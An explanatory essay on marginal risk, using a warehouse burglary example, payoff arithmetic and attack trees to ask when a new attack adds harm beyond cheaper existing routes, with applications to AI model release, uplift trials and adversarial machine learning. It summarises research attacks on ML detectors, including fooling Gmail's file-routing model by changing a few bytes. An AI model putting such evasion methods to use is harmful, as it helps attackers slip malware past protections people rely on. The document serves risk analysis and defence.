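# Judging a new attack by the risk it adds when cheaper attacks already exist

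## What does it mean to judge an attack by what it adds?

Marginal risk is the risk that a new way of causing harm adds to the ways that already exist. The idea comes up when someone demonstrates a new attack and someone else replies that criminals could already do the same damage more easily. Biosecurity researchers, AI developers and people who repair software reason this way when they decide what to fix, release or keep secret. This argument is often correct, but it depends on assumptions about attackers and the future that the person making it rarely states.

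In an invented example, a warehouse full of televisions has a good lock on the front door and a side door that anyone with a crowbar can force. A locksmith shows the owner a new way to pick the front lock, which works but takes practice and special tools. Has the warehouse become less safe?

The owner may well be unconcerned. A burglar who wants her televisions will still go round to the side, as he could the day before, and what the locksmith showed her gives him no reason to change that. The lock is worse than she thought, but whether the warehouse is less safe is a separate question, and answering it requires a few terms.

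### The terms, applied to the warehouse

A *route* is one way of bringing about a given harm, from the attacker's first step to the result. Security writers also call this an "attack vector". Forcing the side door, loading the televisions into a van and driving off is one route. Picking the front lock instead would make it a different route. The definition runs all the way to the result because a burglar who has opened the lock still has to get past the alarm, carry the goods and leave. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines a related term, *attack surface*, as the set of ways an adversary can get into a system and possibly damage it.

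NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *threat actor* as "an individual or a group posing a threat". The term covers both a teenager with a crowbar and a gang that steals to order. Telling them apart is useful because a route that suits the teenager may be useless to the gang. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask analysts to name the likely attackers and their resources before estimating anything else.

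*Absolute risk* is the total expected harm from all routes together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines risk in its glossary as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The owner's absolute risk is her total expected loss to burglars over the coming year, whichever door they use.

*Marginal risk* is a difference between two such totals:

marginal risk = expected harm with the new route − expected harm at the baseline

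Marginal risk is the change in total risk. It is easy to misjudge because how often a new attack is used is at best a clue to that change. Suppose a burglar who would have forced the side door learns to pick the front lock and uses that door instead. Thefts through the front door rise, thefts through the side door fall, and the owner loses the same number of televisions. Someone who counted only front-door break-ins would report a new danger even though the total had not changed.

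The *baseline* is the situation we compare the new route with. The lock-picking technique adds little risk if the owner compares it with the warehouse as it stood yesterday, bad side door included, but a great deal if she compares it with the warehouse as it ought to be, with a sound side door. Both answers are correct because they answer different questions. A claim about marginal risk is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline. The choice can decide the result in AI, where some writers compare a new model with a world before modern AI and others with a world where rival models are already on the market.

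*Uplift* is how much a tool increases an attacker's chance of success, speed or reach compared with a baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) applies the idea to AI models, where uplift is the advantage a determined user gets from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Organisations use the word differently, though. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute links it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model version to the next.

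Uplift also depends on which task the tester picks. The locksmith's tools give a burglar a large uplift in opening the front lock, but they may give him none in getting the televisions out of the building, because he could already do that with the crowbar. To estimate marginal risk, an analyst has to consider not only uplift but also who would try the attack, how often, and how much harm a success would do. Hobbyists who pick locks for fun would gain as much skill from the technique as any burglar, but the owner's expected losses would stay the same.

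### "Marginal" means "added"

"Marginal" has its economic sense here, meaning the extra amount that comes from one more of something. People new to this debate sometimes hear "marginal risk" as "low risk", because in everyday English a marginal difference hardly matters, but the extra risk can be huge. If the warehouse had a steel door at the side, the lock-picking technique might account for nearly all the risk the owner faces.

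The added risk can also be tiny when the total risk is very high. A commenter on a forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* gave a hypothetical example of three AI developers. Each is 80% likely to build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first developer to build one determines the outcome. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or about 89%. With two developers it is about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

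The post itself objects that figures like this one lend respectability to conduct nobody should accept. That is a good objection to a developer who treats a small marginal risk as permission, but it doesn't make the subtraction wrong. The three points correctly measure what the third developer changes, though they don't settle whether anybody should be building such a thing.

The main reason not to use absolute risk throughout is that it is so hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little evidence for calculating their probability. They add that a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. Similarly, the warehouse owner doesn't know how many burglars will come next year, but she can still form a view on whether the locksmith's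 discovery will change the number.

### The argument in full

Written out, the owner's shrug is an argument with five premises:

1. A cheaper route to the same harm exists.
2. Attackers know of it and can use it.
3. They would prefer it to the new route.
4. It will stay open.
5. The new route does not combine with other routes to do more than they could do without it.

Therefore the new route adds no risk.

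"Cheaper" covers more than money. Time, skill and the danger of arrest all count as costs to a burglar.

If every premise holds for every attacker who matters, nobody has a reason to act differently, so expected harm stays the same. The argument needs each premise, though, and small changes to the warehouse example show how it fails when any one of them is missing.

An easier attack reduces the risk that a new one adds only if it leads to the same harm and attackers know about it. Suppose a building has a side door that can be forced with a crowbar and a front door with a lock that can be picked. If the side door opens only onto the loading bay, while the front door leads to an office with a safe, the crowbar is no substitute for the lock pick, because the two routes lead to different losses. If both doors lead to the same place but ivy hides the side door from everyone except the staff,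 the front lock still matters because burglars don't know about the easier route.

It is harder for an outsider to judge which attack an attacker would prefer. Forcing the side door makes noise and leaves splinters, so a gang that wants the theft to go unnoticed until Monday's stock count might gladly spend a month learning to pick the lock instead. An owner who thinks of the side door as the easy way in would be overlooking the gang's need for secrecy.

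The argument can also become unsound over time. If the owner has the side door repaired a week after the demonstration, the front lock becomes the weak point, and the burglars who learned to pick it still know how. The repair undermines the argument even though nobody has discovered anything new about the lock.

The premise about combination is the least obvious of the five. Suppose the alarm panel is just inside the front door and the side door is wide enough for a trolley. One thief quietly picks the front lock and switches off the alarm, then the others force the side door and empty the building. Using either door alone, they could have taken no more than a few televisions.

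Williams and colleagues drew up a similar list for a real case, in which an AI company relaxes its own safeguards because a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. For the danger of misuse to stay the same, bad actors would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as "questionable", since people may use the better-known model even when it suits their purpose less well, and the third as "unlikely". These ratings are judgements, made without measurements of what attackers do, but they are enough to show that nobody should take the premises for granted.

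The conclusion is also a matter of degree. A premise may hold for most attackers but fail for a few, or hold for a year and then stop being true. In such cases the new route adds some risk, perhaps very little, and the amount depends on who the exceptions are. If the one gang that cannot use the side door would also burn the warehouse down afterwards, the new route could add a lot of risk even though every other gang could already get in.

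### Where people use the argument

This approach is most explicit in decisions about AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that many organisations building the most capable systems now assess marginal risk, whereas older safety-critical industries mostly judge a system against a fixed limit of acceptable harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose trained parameters anyone can download, takes a view close to the owner's, that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow, because users can train the model further and weaken its protections.

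In biosecurity the reasoning takes the form of trials, which compare what people can do with an AI model and what they can do without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists such studies from 2023 onwards and adds a large one of its own, with 527 teams playing the attacker. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

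Software security has the longest practice in judging attacks by what they add, because every large program has more flaws than its owners can repair at once. Here, too, AI has given reason to revisit old judgements. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in early 2024 that openly available models added little to the automated search for software flaws, partly because attackers had long had automated tools for it. By the end of 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the day increased the harm from seven of them. The two results are compatible, since one concerns a single technique and the other entire attacks, and the 2025 study advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. Still, they suggest that a finding that something adds little should include the date it was made.

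### Three decisions that need separate answers

Even if we grant the owner of the original warehouse all five premises, what to do depends on who is asking. People use the argument to decide at least three things: whether to fix a weakness, whether to release a tool or model, and whether to publish a finding.

The owner has to decide whether to replace the front lock. While the side door is weak, a new front lock will prevent few thefts, and the money would do more good at the side door. But she controls whether the side door stays weak. If she means to repair it, she should plan for the front lock to matter once she does. She can at least wait and see, since she can still replace the lock next month.

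The locksmith has a different decision to make, which is whether to manufacture and sell his tools. His customers would take them to every building with that make of lock, including buildings whose side doors are solid steel. Those buildings have no easier way in, so the argument that was sound for the warehouse fails for the product. He also can't take the tools back once he has sold them. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same point about downloadable models, which no developer can recall once people have copies, and adds that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. The tools would also help honest locksmiths let people back into their homes. A finding about marginal risk does not measure that benefit, so Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their method as a complete guide to release.

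The locksmith could also publish an article instead of selling anything. Readers would still need to make the tools and practise, so an article helps a burglar less than a finished product does. It also reaches people who can act on it, above all the lock's manufacturer and the owners of those other buildings. But publication can do harm in a way that the five premises don't cover. A thief who had never heard of the warehouse might read about its famous lock, visit, notice the side door, and steal the owner's televisions without picking the lock. The locksmith can also announce that the lock is weak without describing the technique, or tell the manufacturer before the public.

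So the sensible course might be to leave the front lock alone until the side door is fixed, keep the tools off the market, and call the manufacturer that day.

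## When does a cheaper route make a new one irrelevant?

Leaving the front lock alone makes sense only if burglars go on using the side door, and so far that has been a guess. A small model turns the guess into arithmetic. Suppose a success is worth V to an attacker, and each route open to him succeeds with probability p and costs him c to try. On average a route brings him

payoff = pV − c

An attacker takes the route with the highest payoff, or does not attack if no payoff is above zero. His expected harm is the probability that his chosen route succeeds multiplied by the harm a success does. The absolute risk is the sum of this expected harm over all attackers, and the marginal risk of a new route is the change it makes to that sum.

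An attacker's gain can differ from the victim's loss. A thief who can sell a stolen television for a tenth of its price decides whether to steal it based on that amount, even though the owner loses its full value.

Researchers use much the same rule. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models how attacking and defending strategies spread through a population. In that model, attacking is worthwhile only if the benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block the attack, exceeds the cost of launching it. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, sets the same condition for criminals who want money, and adds that the cost must include finding a suitable victim and turning access into cash. Real attackers may not calculate so precisely, but the rule shows what the argument has to assume about them.

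### The warehouse in numbers

Suppose a theft is worth 100 to any thief. Forcing the side door works 20% of the time and costs 5, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. Picking the front lock works 30% of the time and costs 20, so its expected payoff is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Suppose also that a hundred thieves each make one attempt and every theft costs the owner the same amount. All of them choose the side door, and she can expect 20 thefts. She could also expect 20 before the locksmith's demonstration, so the new method adds no risk.

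Lock-picking adds no thefts, even though it works more often than the crowbar and would be worth trying if a thief had no better option. An analyst who multiplied a hundred thieves by lock-picking's 30% success rate would report 30 new thefts when there would be none.

Now suppose there are also ten thieves who cannot use the side door, perhaps because the guard in the yard knows their faces. Until the demonstration they had no way in, so they stayed at home. Lock-picking offers them a payoff of 10, which is better than nothing, so they now come and commit 10 × 0.3 = 3 more thefts, even though the other hundred thieves still behave as the owner predicted.

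If those ten are gone again and the front lock instead leads to goods worth 1,000, the payoff from picking it becomes 0.3 × 1,000 − 20 = 280, and everyone switches to it. Thefts rise only from 20 to 30, but if the owner loses what the thief gains, her expected loss rises from 2,000 to 30,000.

A new route can also leave the owner better off. In the television example, suppose thieves learn of an office window whose latch sometimes fails to catch. Trying it in passing costs 1 and works 17% of the time, for a payoff of 16. That is one more than the side door offers, because each thief gives up 3 in expected gains but saves 4 in costs. All hundred thieves therefore switch to the window, and expected thefts fall from 20 to 17, a marginal risk of −3.

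She shouldn't celebrate yet, because the calculation assumes that the same hundred people turn up. A route is worth trying when pV is greater than c, which means when V is greater than c divided by p. That gives each route a minimum prize:

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Payoff when V = 100 | Smallest V at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side door | 0.20 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Front lock | 0.30 | 20 | 10 | about 67 |
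| Window | 0.17 | 1 | 16 | about 6 |

People who value a theft at between 6 and 25 did not steal before. With the window available they do, and eighteen of them are enough to cancel the fall in thefts. Formal risk estimates can miss this effect. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk from the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage done. They acknowledge that they do not model how a better chance of success would attract more attackers.

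A thief can also repeat a cheaper attack more often. If each thief has 5 to spend, he can afford one attempt on the side door or five on the window. If the latch fails independently each time, the chance that at least one of the five attempts works is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%, so the hundred thieves now commit about 61 thefts instead of 20. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) applies this reasoning to criminals who seek profit from a large population of victims. They can accept a low success rate per attempt, and this becomes easier as the price of running AI models falls.

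Some published estimates of AI risk have also been negative, though for another reason. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated that the AI of late 2025 lowered expected harm in two of its nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. It was also partly an artefact of using language models in place of human experts, because the models often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. An attacker hampered by a tool would stop using it, as the thief in the warehouse would go back to the crowbar. The study could show a fall because it compared a world in which attackers get no benefit from AI with one in which all of them use it, whether or not it helps.

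### The condition for adding nothing

The warehouse cases suggest a general rule. For each attacker, take the payoff of the best route already open to him, and count staying at home as a payoff of zero. If the new route offers no attacker more than that, nobody has a reason to change what he does, and the marginal risk is zero. When the new route does offer some attackers more, then

marginal risk = sum over those who switch of (p_new × H_new − p_old × H_old) + sum over newcomers of (p_new × H_new)

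where H is the harm that a success does to the victim. Attackers' gains decide who appears in the formula, and victims' losses decide how much each of them contributes. So the added risk can also be zero when everyone switches, as long as the switchers do the same expected harm as before.

The formula needs both routes in one calculation, which is difficult. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* had to define its nine scenarios narrowly to estimate them, and it lists the change in total cyber risk as something it could not readily evaluate. If criminals switched from an attack outside those scenarios to one inside them, the estimate would include the added risk from the second attack but not the reduced risk from the first.

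A route that fails to beat an attacker's existing options is a *dominated route* for him. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) uses a stricter sense, in which one attack dominates another if it is cheaper and does more damage. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front. If we replace damage with the chance of success, the side door does not dominate lock-picking in this stricter sense, because lock-picking works more often. Thieves with V = 100 still ignore lock-picking, but someone with more at stake might choose differently.

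Strict dominance is the better ground for dismissing a new attack because it holds however much the attacker wants to succeed. But the result depends on which attributes the analyst has measured. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga note that one attack may be cheaper than another but need more time or a more skilled attacker. An attack that is dominated on cost and damage may still be the only one a beginner can carry out.

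### What makes attackers switch

The condition can fail because of differences in access, as with the extra thieves, or because each success does more harm, as with the richer prize. A new attack can also add harm when it fails. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga describe robbers who use explosives on a cash machine and fail to get the money. The owner still has a wrecked machine, but the harm is zero in a model that counts only successful thefts.

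A thief may choose the more expensive route because it is more likely to succeed. Picking the lock has a higher expected gain than using the side door when 0.3V − 20 is greater than 0.2V − 5, that is, when V is above 150. A thief with a buyer waiting for those televisions might value success at 200. His expected gain is then 35 from the side door and 40 from picking the lock, so he buys the tools. His switch adds only a tenth of an expected theft, because he would otherwise have tried the side door.

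Some analysts assume that cost doesn't matter to the attacker. In *How hard can it be?* (2024), the attacker knows every route and its odds and takes the one most likely to succeed. Under that rule, all hundred thieves pick the lock, and the demonstration adds ten thefts, compared with none under the payoff rule. *How hard can it be?* treats this as a worst case, which seems right for warehouse thieves. The rule may be more realistic when the attacker is a government that badly wants a particular secret.

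The risk of arrest can also change which route thieves prefer. Suppose the costs of 5 and 20 left out this risk, an arrest would cost a thief 100, and the chance of arrest is 10% for forcing the noisy side door and 2% for the lock. The side door's payoff then drops from 15 to 5, while the lock's drops only from 10 to 8. Every thief switches to the lock, and the owner can expect 30 thefts. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, describes a family of models dating from 2006 in which the attacker's outcome depends on gains, costs, the chance of success, the chance of being caught and the penalty.

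Deniability is a different advantage, because the victim may notice the attack and still be unable to say who did it. A picked lock shows no damage, so the police will probably start with the people who have keys, which helps a thief who has none. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models attacks on future mobile networks and reduces each type of attacker's payoff by an expected penalty for attribution or response. Two attackers with identical skills can rank the same routes differently if one has much more to lose from exposure.

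Scale is easy to overlook because researchers usually demonstrate an attack on a single target. Suppose the 20 for lock-picking consists of 15 for tools and practice, needed only once, and 5 for each night's work. For one warehouse, the side door is still the better choice. For two warehouses with the same locks and equally bad side doors, lock-picking becomes the better choice. It nets the thief 2 × 30 − 15 − 10 = 35, while using the crowbar on the side doors nets 2 × 15 = 30. At ten warehouses, lock-picking nets 235 and the crowbar 150.

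Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of victims, and notes that most kinds of attack are not. An attack that requires separate work on each victim, such as guessing a password from the name of someone's dog, is not scalable. So an analyst has to estimate the cost of a new attack at the scale on which attackers would use it. Cheaper learning has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If better instruction cut the cost of tools and practice from 15 to 9, lock-picking would have a payoff of 16 and would beat the side door even for one night.

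Finally, the condition can fail because attackers use both routes. The original example's result of zero added thefts assumed that each thief makes only one attempt. Suppose instead that a thief tries the side door first and, if he finds a lorry parked against it, tries the front lock. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that one of them works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. He pays 15 for tools and practice beforehand, 5 for the side door, and another 5 in the 80% of cases where he goes on to the lock, for an average total of 24. His average payoff is 20, compared with 15 from the side door alone. If all hundred thieves do the same, lock-picking adds 24 thefts, even though it is worse than the side door for a thief who uses only one route.

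Murray and colleagues therefore make analysts state whether an attacker can try every alternative (the *OR* setting) or only one (the *CHOICE* setting), for instance because a first attempt would expose him. If a guard calls the police at the first noise, the warehouse falls under CHOICE, and the new method again adds no risk. Without the guard, an attacker whose first attempt fails can still try the second-best route.

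### Attack trees

We can compare two doors by hand, but real systems have dozens of routes, many of which share steps. Security engineers often draw these routes as an *attack tree*. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, at the top and the ways of achieving it on branches below. An attacker might pick the safe's lock, cut it open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. Some branches divide again. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker has to both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers.

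In an attack tree, we assign costs to the steps at the bottom and use them to calculate the costs above. If any one branch is enough, the attacker's cost is that of the cheapest branch. If he needs all of them, the costs add. In the warehouse example, picking the lock costs 20, with 15 for tools and practice and 5 for the night's work, while using the side door costs 5. The thief can use either door, so stealing the televisions costs 5, as it did before the locksmith arrived. To claim that a new attack doesn't matter is to claim that adding its branch leaves the cost at the top of the tree unchanged.

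Schneier's best-known example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but he judged in 1999 that it hardly mattered, because there were much easier ways to read someone's messages, such as recording what they typed. He also warned that the costs in an attack tree change as attacks become easier, so a ranking from 1999 is no guide to which key length to choose now.

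Defending against the cheapest attack also raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest one. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. A higher salary for that person raises the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can use threats instead.

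A tree of costs can be misleading because it leaves out the prize and the chance of success. When the front lock led to goods worth 1,000, the owner's expected loss rose fifteenfold, but the tree would have shown no change because the cheapest way in still cost 5. The faulty window reduced thefts among the original hundred thieves, even though it cut the cost of the cheapest way in from 5 to 1. Schneier recommends recording several values for each branch and matching them to particular attackers. For example, organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students probably won't bribe anyone.

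Attack trees are also good at revealing attacks that matter only in combination. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga give the example of a factory whose production an attacker wants to stop. A cyberattack costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Breaking in through a door costs 2 units and does only $10,000 of damage, so by itself it is a worse option than the cyberattack. But an attacker who spends another 3 units on a bomb can break in, destroy the production robot and cause $310,000 of damage. Someone who compared only the break-in with the cyberattack would dismiss the break-in, even though it is a necessary step in the most damaging attack on the factory.

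### Weakest links and total effort

Taking the cheapest branch assumes that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link, which is one way the whole can depend on its parts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally measured a shared good by adding up what each member of a community provides. He argued that the smallest contribution decides the result in some cases and the largest does in others.

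In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways individual efforts can combine to protect a system. In the *total effort* case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the *weakest link* case, it depends only on the wall's lowest point. In the *best shot* case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

Suppose the wall has ten stretches, nine of them 5 metres high and one 2 metres high. A surveyor discovers that one of the 5-metre stretches is really 4. An enemy who can choose where to climb will still choose the 2-metre stretch, so the discovery makes no difference. Under total effort, strength depends on the sum of the heights, which has fallen from 47 to 46, so the city is a little less safe than people thought. Every new weakness then adds some risk, however many worse ones exist. Under best shot, a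 weakness can also be irrelevant, but for the opposite reason, because a higher wall still stands behind it. This applies to safeguards in series, where the attacker has to get past all of them.

Varian mainly asks who does the work when many people share a defence. If reliability depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost determines it, and the others leave the work to him. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the least to gain relative to cost determines it. Adding people therefore makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. For example, if each tenant of a warehouse is responsible for one door, having more tenants makes it more likely that one of them has neglected his door. Someone who says that an easier way in already exists will then be right more often.

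Judging this correctly requires knowing which link is weakest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* describes a defender who protects one asset against several threats and must choose her defences under uncertainty. Our warehouse owner is in that position if she may have misjudged the cost of picking her lock. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that picking the lock costs thieves 10 instead of 20. In that case its payoff would be 20, all hundred thieves would switch to it, and she would suffer ten more thefts. Her best guess is still that the new method adds no thefts, but the expected number of added thefts is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

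Whether the weakest-link rule applies depends on the attacker as well as the defence. A burglar who has picked out one warehouse can inspect it and choose the weakest door. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), criminals who attack internet users in bulk face a sum-of-effort defence, because they have to make money on average across everyone they attack and can't tailor the method to each person's worst habit. Knowing the name of a user's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts would bring in.

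Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 would pay, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must choose victims by a visible sign that is 500 times more common among targets that would pay than among those that wouldn't.

For a gang working through a whole town, then, the owner's bad side door may not count as a cheaper route. Suppose one warehouse in ten has such a door, and the gang can't tell which without spending 5 on an attempt. The average attempt brings in 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, which is 3 less than it costs, so the gang leaves side doors alone. But if every warehouse has the same front lock, the gang can pay 15 once for tools and practice, and after that each night of lock-picking costs 5 and brings in 30. Lock-picking is then the gang's first profitable method, even though the owner, looking only at her own building, would say that the locksmith had shown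 thieves a harder way to do what they could already do.

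## Do real attackers take the cheapest route?

We assumed that the thieves in the warehouse compared payoffs, but real criminals may not. Machine learning is a good place to check. Researchers have published thousands of papers on fooling AI models, while spammers, fraudsters and malware writers have been trying to get past similar models to make money. If attackers take the cheapest route, they should have left most of the researchers' techniques unused.

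### Knocking over the stop sign

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a machine-learning model go wrong. In the best-known kind, the attacker starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model gives the wrong label. Attackers in research papers usually find these changes by computing *gradients*, which means using the model's internal numbers to work out which small changes would push its answer furthest towards a mistake.

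Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, wanted to know who would ever need such an attack. They surveyed papers that proposed defences and found that well over fifty of them shared much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image x with the correct label y and may add a change δ, as long as its size stays below a limit ε:

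maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here L measures how wrong the model's answer is. A defence does well if the model still answers correctly after the worst change the attacker can find. Under the rules, the attacker can't pick a different image, make an obvious change, or attack without changing the image.

The usual example used to motivate this work was a stop sign, subtly altered so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants this result can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

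The other scenarios were little more plausible. Malware writers control their whole program and care only that it still works, so they have no reason to limit themselves to a tiny change in a randomly chosen file. Sophisticated malware writers were already producing viruses that vary from copy to copy. For face recognition, researchers had designed glasses that made a system mistake the wearer for somebody else. Gilmer and colleagues thought an attacker at a checkpoint with a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool the guard as well as the camera. A cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger sum would still look wrong to the bank teller who checked it later.

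Gilmer and colleagues then sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but his viewers want to see it and will put up with odd cropping. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can build the image from scratch. They found a plausible real case for every category except the one in which people must not be able to tell the altered input from the original. Being harder to notice often helped, since it could give an attacker deniability or let him use the attack for longer, but he didn't need it in any of their cases.

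Defending against the wrong attack can also do harm. Many of the defences made models worse at classifying ordinary images, which helps an attacker who tries unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison in which one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the method it defended against were present at least 7.1% of the time. Whether to install the defence therefore depends on how attackers behave, which the experiment could not measure.

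One of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of ordinary mistakes a model makes is a poor guide to its security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find a mistake easily, repeat it reliably and use it against many models. Gradient methods can do well on all three. Knocking down a stop sign is still easier than a gradient attack, but Goodfellow's argument suggests that a gradient attack could become the easier option where an attacker has to get past a model thousands of times.

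### What attackers have been seen doing

Gilmer and colleagues based their argument on what a sensible attacker would do, and called their own scenarios sketches. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no evidence of a real case that came from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

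They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, fake pages that trick people into entering passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which were passed to human experts. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades and still worked.

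This is good evidence that old methods remain useful, but weaker evidence that nobody uses new ones. The researchers looked at pages that left the detector uncertain, so they would have missed a phishing page built well enough that the detector labeled it legitimate with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

They also found that researchers had been measuring the effort and expense of attacks badly. The usual measure is the number of queries, or how many times the attacker has to try an input on the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first-placed team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. An attacker who wants to save time might well prefer the third-placed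 method. Of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that there is still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it relies on Apruzzese's earlier work rather than a new search. The paper's explanation is that outsiders can't see inside a deployed detector or easily test inputs on it, while blindly making simple changes takes almost no resources.

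That explanation also implies when gradients should become worthwhile, and researchers have since found such a case. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how Gmail scans attachments. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow, so a small model first identifies each file's type and sends the file to the right specialist scanner. Google had published the same version of the model that Gmail was using, which gave outsiders the access they normally lack.

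Disguising malware from a specialist scanner is laborious, and it turned out to be easier to misdirect the file so that the specialist never scans it. The researchers fooled the model that routes files to scanners in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, and they confirmed with Gmail's permission that such files could get through the whole system. They then helped Google install a stronger version of the model. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to fool that version 20% of the time.

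So the ranking of routes for Gmail was the opposite of the ranking for stop signs, even though the technique was much the same. The researchers carried out the attack themselves and did not report criminals using it. Still, anyone who dismissed gradient attacks in general because "real attackers don't bother" would have missed a weakness in one of the world's largest email services.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

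An attack can also go unused because no version of it is profitable. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio at Microsoft studied this, and the previous section's condition on profit comes from their work. They began by asking why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though most neglect basic precautions.

Part of the answer is that there are few attackers relative to potential victims. Herley imagines two million cybercriminals, about a third as many as the world's software developers, facing two billion internet users. Each criminal would have a thousand people to attack, so he couldn't give each of them the persistent, personal attention that security textbooks assume. If attacks cost nothing, Herley adds, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

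Attacks that scale avoid this problem, but a message sent to millions of people alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals. An attacker who instead puts work into each victim has to know which victims are worth it. The attacker in Herley's earlier example needed a sign 500 times more common among people who would pay than among people who wouldn't. For comparison, he cites mammograms, which after decades of medical research flag women who have cancer about 14 times as often as women who don't. Herley concludes in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers who work victim by victim need wealth to be both visible and concentrated in a few people.

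A thief who gets into a bank account must also get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a "money mule", a person who receives the payment and sends it on in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley thought this need for mules was what really limited password theft, which would explain why stolen bank details reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of what the accounts held. He also cites an estimate that the owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 made just $2.7 million.

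The same reasoning applies to published software flaws. Each flaw makes an attack possible, but someone has to write an *exploit*, the code that uses the flaw to gain access, and then find a use for the access. A criminal who wants as many computers as possible, no matter whose, has little reason to write a new exploit while his old one still works, so the number of published flaws is a poor predictor of attacks.

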